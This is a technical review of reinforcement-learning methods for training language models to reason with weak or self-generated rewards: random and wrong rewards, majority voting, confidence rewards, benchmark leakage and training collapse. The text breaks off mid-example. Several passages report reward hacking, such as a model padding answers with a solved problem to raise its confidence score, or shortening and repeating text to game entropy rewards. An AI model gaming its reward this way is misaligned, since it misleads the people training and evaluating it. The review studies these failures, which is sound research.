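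The small model learned to solve its one training problem within 100 steps but kept improving on the tests long afterward. The reward could still provide a training signal because the entropy bonus caused occasional mistakes. When one of eight attempts is wrong, it has an advantage of −2.65, while each correct attempt has +0.38. Wang and colleagues suggest that penalizing these mistakes acts as a check on the model while it explores other ways of writing solutions. Its answers to the training problem eventually became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

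Other models gained less. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 with the sail problem alone, and to 43.2% with the full set. A small Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions went from 60.9% to 71.6% on AMC, a set of competition problems, with the sail problem alone, and to 80.6% with the full set. The other 1,208 answers added 9 points for that model, perhaps because it had less to gain from tidying its output. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the one-example result to physics, chemistry and biology, using a mathematics problem chosen or constructed to require many skills.

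### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the information from the reward altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500, with five different rewards:

| Reward | An attempt scores 1 if... | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | +27.1 |
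| Wrong label | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer in a box | +13.8 |

The wrong-label experiment needed gold answers to identify the problems on which the majority was wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels helped because many were close to the right answer, and because an attempt has to reach a readable answer to match any label.

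The random result is harder to explain. GRPO compares each attempt with its group, so random rewards give an average advantage of zero. Even if most attempts were right, the rewards would not favor them on average, because most of the penalized attempts would be right as well.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the cap on the size of each update, known as *clipping*. The cap is proportional to a token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% in one update, while a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. Random upward updates therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When the team removed the cap, random rewards improved some runs and made others worse.

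One such tendency that helped this model was writing Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing each answer to start with a sentence about using Python produced much of the same improvement without training, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

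Many researchers take these results as evidence that reinforcement learning, at least at the scale of these experiments, mostly brings out abilities that a model already had. If so, gold answers matter less than they seem to, because several other signals can bring out the same abilities. However, gold answers had a different effect on how often the model wrote Python. With them, the share of answers containing code rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, while the weaker rewards only made its existing habit of writing code more common.

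### The Qwen objection

The gains were concentrated in Qwen models. Shao and colleagues gave the same rewards to Llama models and to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Random and wrong rewards usually left these models' performance unchanged or made it worse, and OLMo improved significantly only with gold answers. One-example training and a method based on majority votes also worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. The team advised testing any new reward on several model families, since Qwen models had become the standard choice for this research.

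Leaked test questions could explain why Qwen was different. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. Its training data almost certainly included many of the MATH500 problems.

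Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, long expressions with random numbers that no model could have seen. Training on these problems with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards had succeeded earlier because of leaked problems, not because of Qwen's general strength in mathematics.

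The arithmetic test is good evidence that correct answers can teach something random rewards can't. It is weaker evidence that leakage is the whole explanation, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. A habit that helps on MATH500 may not help with long calculations. Wu and colleagues' leakage figures also vary a lot between benchmarks. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of the problems, yet Wang and colleagues raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 11.0% to 27.9% with the sail problem. Memorized questions can hardly explain that gain, although better formatting might.

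*Spurious Rewards* also tested its models on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. Gold answers had a clear advantage on that benchmark, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and gold answers added 15.3. A reward can therefore look much more useful on an older benchmark than it is.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model started with such a low score if, as the leakage explanation holds, it had already memorized the answers. One possible reason is that researchers measured the starting score badly.

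### Badly measured starting points

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example paper. In most of them, the accuracy reported for the untrained model was well below that in Qwen's own releases or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts, a suitable sampling temperature, a high enough output limit to finish the answer and a few worked examples would have produced the same improvement without training. Some of the official scores did use worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat those scores.

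The prompt alone can substantially change these models' accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the 21.4 points from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template (the standard wrapping around a user's question) substantially lowered the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy lost to the template.

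Checking answers helps even after accounting for poor baselines. Wang and colleagues compared checking the answer with checking only its format, in runs that started from the same model, and checking the answer gave 7.4 points more on MATH500. A low starting score would exaggerate both gains but can't explain the gap between them. This kind of comparison is therefore much more informative about the value of a gold answer than a before-and-after score.

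### Random rewards on other models

Later experiments suggest that the effect is not entirely specific to Qwen. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a larger reasoning model. Llama3.1-8B could complete few MATH500 problems in Wu and colleagues' test, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for gains in that family. Chen and colleagues also dispute the role of clipping. By their calculation, the bias it introduces is too small to teach the model anything. Clipping does make the model's outputs more uniform, but this doesn't reliably improve accuracy. The paper also cites contrary experiments by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

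*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removes the problems as well as the gold answers from training. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on sequences of random tokens, with a coin toss as the reward. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different with random tokens alone. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so formatting may again account for part of the rise. The researchers saw the same pattern in a Qwen and a Llama model.

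*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, considers it open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The studies all show that what a model has learned beforehand can matter more than the quality of its rewards. The obvious experiment is to vary that earlier learning while keeping the rewards the same.

### Changing what the model already knows

Rahman and colleagues first compared Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links) under three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, wrong answers in the answer key, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs.

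With eight mathematics problems, the training reward of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept rising for about 300 steps, and its MATH500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct neared its highest training reward after only 55 steps, largely by memorizing, and gained 10.8 points. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, according to a language model used as a judge. Llama needed at least 512 problems to make meaningful progress, while the number of problems made little difference for Qwen in mathematics and science.

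For the noisy answer keys, the team replaced some gold answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. This is a harsher test than changing answers at random because it rewards a mistake the model often makes, like a key that gives 7 for the fraction problem. When Wang and colleagues changed 60% of the answers by small random amounts, scores fell by only 1.3 points on average. Replacing up to 30% of the answers with frequent wrong ones did little harm to most models. In mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% replaced, but Llama models got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

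Qwen models also got worse from 50% on the graph puzzles, which are rare in training text. Unfamiliarity with the subject fits this result better than a general trait of the Qwen family, since the same models coped well in the other two subjects.

Results were poorer when the reward used no gold answers. Only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics improved with majority votes. A general Qwen model improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own output led to collapse in every setting.

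To test whether earlier training was the cause, the team prepared four versions of Llama3.2-3B-Base. They either left the model as it was or trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then taught it to imitate either full reasoning or only the final solutions for the same 43,500 problems. Finally, they trained each version with reinforcement learning in separate runs with eight problems, with 70% wrong answers, and with majority votes.

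The version trained on both the extra text and the full reasoning did best in all three settings, including on a science test outside its training subject. Full reasoning without the extra text brought modest gains, except with the noisy answer key, where the gains were negligible. The version trained on the extra text and then on final solutions alone failed with eight problems and with majority votes. If leaked test questions in the mathematical text had caused the improvement, this version should have benefited too, because it was trained on the same text.

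Llama could therefore be made to behave much like Qwen, which strongly supports the view that earlier training determines how well a model copes with poor labels. But the method still needed many human answers, most of them at an earlier stage of training. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning examples whose final answers were correct, so the model had already learned from 43,500 checked solutions before the last stage, which needed only eight labelled problems.

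### Mixing gold answers with pseudo-labels

A developer with a small budget might pay for a few gold answers and use majority-vote labels for the other problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) takes this approach, called *active label acquisition*, in which the developer chooses which problems are worth a gold answer.

The researchers first compared training with gold answers, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing the wrong ones. With the unfiltered labels, performance improved early and then declined rapidly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the decline, because training on wrong answers made the model more likely to repeat them in later votes. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable. That comparison needed a gold answer for every problem to identify the wrong labels, so it shows what a perfect filter could achieve, but not how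 close a filter could get with fewer gold answers.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that removing bad labels can matter more than adding good ones. When they made 90% of the answers in their set of 1,209 problems wrong, about 120 correct answers remained. The model trained on this set averaged 31.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 35.0% after training on the sail problem alone.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Wilson and colleagues found that flipping up to 30% of correct-or-incorrect grades at random left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same share by a rule common to all problems destroyed it. A small budget of gold answers would therefore help most with mistakes that a model repeats across many problems. These mistakes may be hard to find by looking for disagreement among the model's attempts. On the fraction problem, nine of the sixteen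 attempts agreed on 7, so requesting gold answers only where the vote was close could easily have left this problem unchecked.

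## Can a model's agreement with itself replace the gold answer?

When several attempts at a problem reach the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, and a program can count matching answers without an answer key. He and colleagues sort the rewards that a model can compute from its own output into two families. One rewards the final answers that are common across several attempts, while the other scores each attempt by the model's confidence while writing it. In some experiments, training with either kind of reward has come within a few points of training with gold answers, but the results depend heavily on what the model can already do.

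### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method in the first family, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the questions of a benchmark, without their answers, before testing it on the same questions. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sample 64 attempts and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
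3. Keep 32 of the attempts for training. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model with GRPO, as if the label were a gold answer.

Training goes through the MATH500 questions 10 times and the much smaller AIME set 80 times. Each pass takes a new vote, so the labels can improve if the model does.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method, which they called Self-Rewarded Training. They sampled 32 attempts per problem, took a vote among those with a readable final answer, and trained on all 32. Reinforcement learning usually needs that many attempts anyway, so the vote needs no extra computing. In their main experiments, they trained on one set of problems and tested on others.

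### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose gold answer is 15. Four attempts end in 12, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. With the gold answer, a quarter of the attempts are correct, so the advantages are the same as in the fraction problem. With the vote, the label is 12 and four rewards are 1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5:

| Final answer | Attempts | Advantage with the gold answer | Advantage with the vote |
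|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| 15 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Training on the vote makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely and the correct one less likely, so 12 can get a larger share of each later vote, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Taking more samples would not help here. Suppose the proportions in the table are the model's true probabilities, 50% for 12 and 25% for 15. With eight attempts, 15 gets more votes than 12 about 15% of the time; with 64 attempts, less than 1%. More samples identify the model's most probable answer more reliably, but that helps only if the answer is correct. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority.

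A vote also discards information. It reduces dozens of attempts to a single answer and treats all the others alike, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Some methods use softer rewards. EMPO, one of those that He and colleagues list, groups attempts by meaning and rewards each attempt with its group's share of all attempts. In the example, the rewards would be 0.5 for 12, 0.25 for 15 and 0.125 for each of the others, giving advantages of +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The correct answer, 15, is penalised less than with a plain vote, but training still favours 12.

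Another method, Co-Reward, adds a second vote on a reworded version of the question. This could expose a mistake that depends on the wording, but not one the model makes with both wordings. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that votes can amplify errors when agreement is weak, and its method accepts a label only under strict conditions. Such a rule might reject 12 here, since it has only half the votes, but not a mistake that nearly every attempt makes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still had no formal account of when these labels are reliable.

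### Rewarding confidence

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives nearly all the probability to one token, it is confident about what comes next. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used this as a reward in a method called Intuitor. Their measure, *self-certainty*, is

self-certainty = (1/T) · Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T·V)) · Σ_t Σ_j log( V · p_t(j) )

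where T is the number of tokens in the attempt, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_t(j) is the probability of token j at position t. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p_t is from it. Self-certainty is therefore zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few.

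Two other methods from 2025, EM-RL and RENT, use *token entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

reward = −(1/T) · Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p_t) = −Σ_j p_t(j) · log p_t(j)

The minus sign in front means that less uncertainty earns a higher reward. A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to compare the two measures at a single position:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
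|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.12 | −1.28 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.97 | −0.14 |

Both rewards rise sharply from the first row to the second, where one token becomes much more likely than the others. From the second row to the third, that token keeps the same probability and two of the others become even less likely. The entropy reward barely changes, but self-certainty rises by almost half because it depends much more on how low the unlikely tokens' probabilities are. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long outputs.

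*No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that these methods replace only the reward, so the learning algorithm can stay the same. In Intuitor, GRPO compares each attempt's self-certainty with the average for its group. Suppose the four attempts ending in 12 score 22, 21, 19 and 18; the two ending in 15, the correct answer, score 23 and 17; the one ending in 9 scores 16; and the one ending in 20 scores 24. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 2.74, so the two correct attempts get advantages of +1.10 and −1.10. The attempt ending in 20 gets the highest advantage, +1.46.

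Neither formula gives the final answer a special role. A confidence reward can therefore favour a correct attempt that a vote would penalize, or a wrong answer that no other attempt reached. The reward helps only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right.

### How close the results come to gold answers

Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward with gold answers in the same experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with seven attempts per problem. They then tested it on two mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks:

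| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Gold answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, the vote did almost exactly as well as the gold answers, and self-certainty was two to three points behind. On the programming tests, self-certainty did best, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because self-certainty rewards the whole attempt instead of only its result. The results from their smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, only partly support this idea. Self-certainty beat gold answers on LiveCodeBench (9.9% to 5.6%) but lost on CRUXEval-O (29.6% to 32.8%).

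Before training, the small model scored 9.0% on MATH500 and often produced repetitive nonsense. Training with self-certainty raised its score to 53.0%, compared with 56.0% for training with gold answers. As in the one-example experiments, much of the gain probably came from tidier output.

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current version of the model. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model instead, after about 100 updates the model had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy fell.

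Shafayat and colleagues tested voting on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three sets of training problems. They measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which they kept out of training. With 12,000 problems from MATH, or 919 from earlier AIME competitions, voting roughly matched the best results from gold answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, voting reached 75% of the final performance of training with gold answers. In all three cases, the model's best accuracy was about double its starting accuracy.

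On DAPO, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps, whereas it kept improving slowly when the model was trained with gold answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early and using a small set of problems with gold answers to decide when.

### Learning from the test questions

TTRL produced some of the largest gains. After training on each benchmark's questions separately, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL approached the results of training models on the same test questions with the gold answers, which should be close to the best possible.

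The model trained with TTRL also outperformed the original model's majority vote. Older forms of self-training, in which a model learns to imitate the attempts that won a single round of voting, would probably not do this. TTRL can because it takes new votes throughout training. As a smaller Qwen model trained on AMC, the accuracy of its single attempts and of its majority vote rose together, so the later labels were more accurate than the first ones.

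MATH500 is a doubtful test of Qwen models because many of its questions were probably in their training data, but TTRL also worked on other model families. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. A Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Better formatting is a less likely explanation for that gain, because the model could already write long solutions. Mistral-Nemo improved by 10 points on MATH500 but fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, where it started with almost no correct answers for the vote to select.

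Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH500:

| Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 tokens | 624 tokens |
| Level 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 tokens | 672 tokens |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 tokens | 985 tokens |

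They attribute the smaller gains on hard questions to the model's lack of relevant knowledge. Before training, the model did nearly as badly on the easiest questions as on the hardest, and it wrote longer answers to the easiest. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the early failures may have come from rambling rather than from mathematical errors, and a vote can correct rambling without much information about the right answers.

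### When the model is too weak

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes in the same way with each reward. Their accuracy on MATH500 was:

| Parameters | No training | Gold answer | Vote (TTRL) | Self-certainty (Intuitor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
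| 3 billion | 54.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 59.6% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |

For the largest model, the three rewards worked almost equally well. The smallest model improved only with gold answers, and voting left it unable to solve these problems. Early in training, often none of its attempts at a problem were correct, so the vote could only produce a wrong label.

A model with a low starting score can still improve greatly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% on MATH500 and did so with every reward. It started at 55.3% on GSM8K, so it could already reason to some extent and probably had trouble presenting its answers to the harder questions. *Label-free steering* (2026) reports that voting raised the scores of two 1.5-billion-parameter models from near zero by 54 and 37 points.

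Harder training problems worsened the smallest model's results. It did best when Roy and colleagues trained it only on the two easiest levels, and failed almost completely when they included the fourth. They then trained it on easy problems first, added problems written by a language model, and skipped any problem on which no two attempts agreed. These changes brought it to 32.8% on MATH500 without gold answers, only a point below its result with them. Ordering the problems was still a form of supervision, since someone or something had to judge their difficulty.

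Results also vary between experiments. In Roy and colleagues' tests, Intuitor cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 73.3% to 26.6%, whereas the same model improved by 12 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Training on gold answers also lowered the score in Roy and colleagues' tests, to 66.5%, so their training or testing set-up may be partly responsible for the difference.

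Repeated runs can differ just as much. In one test, *Label-free steering* used votes to train only a small part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three random seeds. Final accuracy on MATH500 averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, while the best accuracy in each run averaged 71.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable.

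### When answers are hard to compare

Voting requires a program that can extract each answer and decide which answers are the same, which is easy when the answers are numbers. He and colleagues point out that many other tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers, so voting doesn't apply to them directly. EMPO extends the approach to more tasks by grouping answers by meaning, but it relies on another judgment about which answers are equivalent.

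Voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct programs can have very different text. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards instead of voting, including self-certainty and token entropy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and compared the results with those from training on test-case rewards.

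On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with test cases reached 15.4% after 100 steps. The model trained with token entropy, a confidence reward, did slightly better at first, peaking at 16.6% after 30 steps, but then declined. The one trained with self-certainty, another confidence reward, peaked at about 15% and fell to 9.3% by step 200. With a longer output limit in testing, the model trained with test cases reached 17.9% at step 80, and the best model trained with a confidence reward reached 14.7%.

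The confidence rewards also cut the model's average output from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, compared with 5,300 for the model trained with test cases. Jin and colleagues also saw outputs shrink in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Short answers earned higher confidence scores no matter how hard the problem was, so the model could raise its reward by leaving out reasoning it needed.

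This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who improved a model's programming with self-certainty. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B directly on programming problems, raising its LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 15.3%. But that run lasted only 50 steps, about as long as self-certainty kept helping in Jin and colleagues' main experiment. The two papers also used different models, so training length may not fully explain the difference. Their findings also differ on whether confidence remains informative. Zhao and colleagues found that training with self-certainty made the measure better at separating right answers from wrong ones in mathematics. In Jin and colleagues' longer programming run, confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed.

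Jin and colleagues then tried training with confidence rewards first and switching to test cases later. Switching at step 50 gave 15.1%, about the same as using test cases from the start, while switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. An early switch could reduce the number of test cases needed, but it didn't produce a better model.

### Labels that predict one another

Voting compares a model's attempts at the same problem, while in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) look for agreement across different problems. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. The labels can be judgments, such as whether a proposed solution is correct, so the method doesn't need short final answers to tally.

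The version for large datasets works like this:

1. The pretrained model labels every question, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions. For example, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct.
2. The algorithm divides the questions into groups at random, but keeps questions together if their labels could contradict each other.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups. That copy then relabels the group, and the algorithm again removes contradictions.
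4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

Suppose the model has wrongly accepted a solution that ends in 12, but has rejected similar reasoning in most other problems. A copy trained on those other judgments may reject this solution too, correcting a mistake that a vote among the eight attempts would have reinforced. The method doesn't correct the mistake if the model accepts the same faulty reasoning everywhere, because consistent mistakes can also be predicted from one another.

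*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched ordinary fine-tuning on gold labels. It attributes their success to the pretrained model, which makes some sets of labels more probable than others. Choosing the most probable set keeps the model from fitting arbitrary labels, as a preference for simple explanations does. How well this works depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so the paper calls the search itself unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised.

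## Why can wrong self-generated labels still help, and why does training later collapse?

A model that trains on its own majority votes often improves even when many of the votes are wrong, but with further training its accuracy often falls, sometimes to almost nothing. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations at different scales. He et al. follow the answers to one problem at a time, while Wilson et al. follow the combined effect of a batch of problems on the parameters the model uses for all of them.

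### How voting strengthens the leading answer

Suppose a share p of a model's attempts at a problem end in the majority answer. Training looks for a new share, q, that earns more reward without moving the model too far from its current behaviour. In other words, it maximizes

q − β · [ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

The first q is the expected reward, because an attempt gets 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new shares and the old ones, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The maximum is where the derivative is zero:

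log( q/(1 − q) ) = log( p/(1 − p) ) + 1/β

Taking exponentials gives q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p), so each idealized update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72. An answer with a 40% share has odds of 0.67, which become 1.81 after one update, or a share of 64%. A rival answer that starts at 25% shrinks at the same time:

| Idealized updates | Majority answer | Rival answer |
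|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

This calculation doesn't use the gold answer, so the numbers are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the rival answer is correct, three updates still nearly eliminate it.

Real training takes only a small step after each vote, so it makes only part of the change the derivation describes. But the penalty is usually much weaker than β = 1. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.005, which makes the factor e^200. The derivation also penalizes drift from the latest version of the model. A penalty for drifting from a fixed original copy would stop the answer at 64% if β were 1, but would hardly restrain it at 0.005.

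He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update moves at least a fixed fraction of the way to the idealized update. Without the second assumption, the share could keep rising by ever smaller amounts and never approach 100%. Different solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model's working can still vary.

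The researchers checked the assumptions on four MATH500 problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 attempts per vote. On each problem the same answer led throughout, and its share of the attempts rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. But with so many attempts, chance rarely changes which answer wins. The main experiments used eight attempts per vote, so the first assumption is less secure there.

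They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, again one at a time, for 100 passes each, this time rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's top answer, produced by always picking the most probable token, went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its correctness didn't change, and training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already favored.

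Ye and colleagues report what looks like the end point of this process. They trained a small Llama model on benchmark questions using votes and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its single-attempt accuracy barely moved, from 6.9% to 6.7%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts dropped from 23.3% to 6.7%. Both measures can be 6.7% after training only if the model solved two problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28.

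### Where the theorem runs out

If every problem settled on its initial majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would move to that of the initial vote, usually higher than where it started, and stay there. The theorem therefore can't explain a collapse, or why the model that Zuo and colleagues trained with TTRL became more accurate than its own initial vote.

He and colleagues nevertheless saw collapse when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early on, majority votes matched or beat gold answers on three benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of attempts for five self-computed rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

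The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole attempt led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, and the model lowered the average by repeating predictable text.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with Self-Rewarded Training on DAPO. A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid this decline. Wilson and colleagues estimate from the published curves that Qwen3-14B-Base, trained by that method on DAPO, went from about 52% to 71% on MATH500 by the end of its run, compared with 86.5% for training with gold answers. When Ye and colleagues trained the same base model with voting, its accuracy on a set of 5,000 MATH problems rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%.

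When training collapses depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand. He et al. measured how often the reward from a vote matched the reward from the gold answer. This accuracy collapsed by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for another 1.5B Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Training can collapse, or improve a model beyond its initial vote, only if training on one problem changes the answers to others. He and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model separately on six problems where the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that had improved in the 25-problem experiment, so the researchers already knew that greater confidence would help on them.

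### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Training computes a change to the model's parameters from each problem in a batch, then applies the sum. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, and matters when many wrong labels push the shared parameters in the same direction.

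To compare votes with gold answers, Wilson and colleagues split the update from the votes into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − c) · G_gold + E

G_gold is the update that gold answers would produce from the same attempts, and E is at right angles to it. The number c measures *shrinkage*. If c is 0.2, the model moves only 80% as far in the gold direction, much as if the learning rate were lower. E is the *misdirection*, a change that the gold answers don't call for. Its size relative to the gold update, R, follows from

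R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1) · ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g]

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The typical size of one problem's error is s_e, and that of its gold contribution is s_g. The most important quantity is the *error coherence*, ρ_e, which measures how much the errors from different problems point the same way. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The same measure for the gold contributions is ρ_g.

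For example, suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02:

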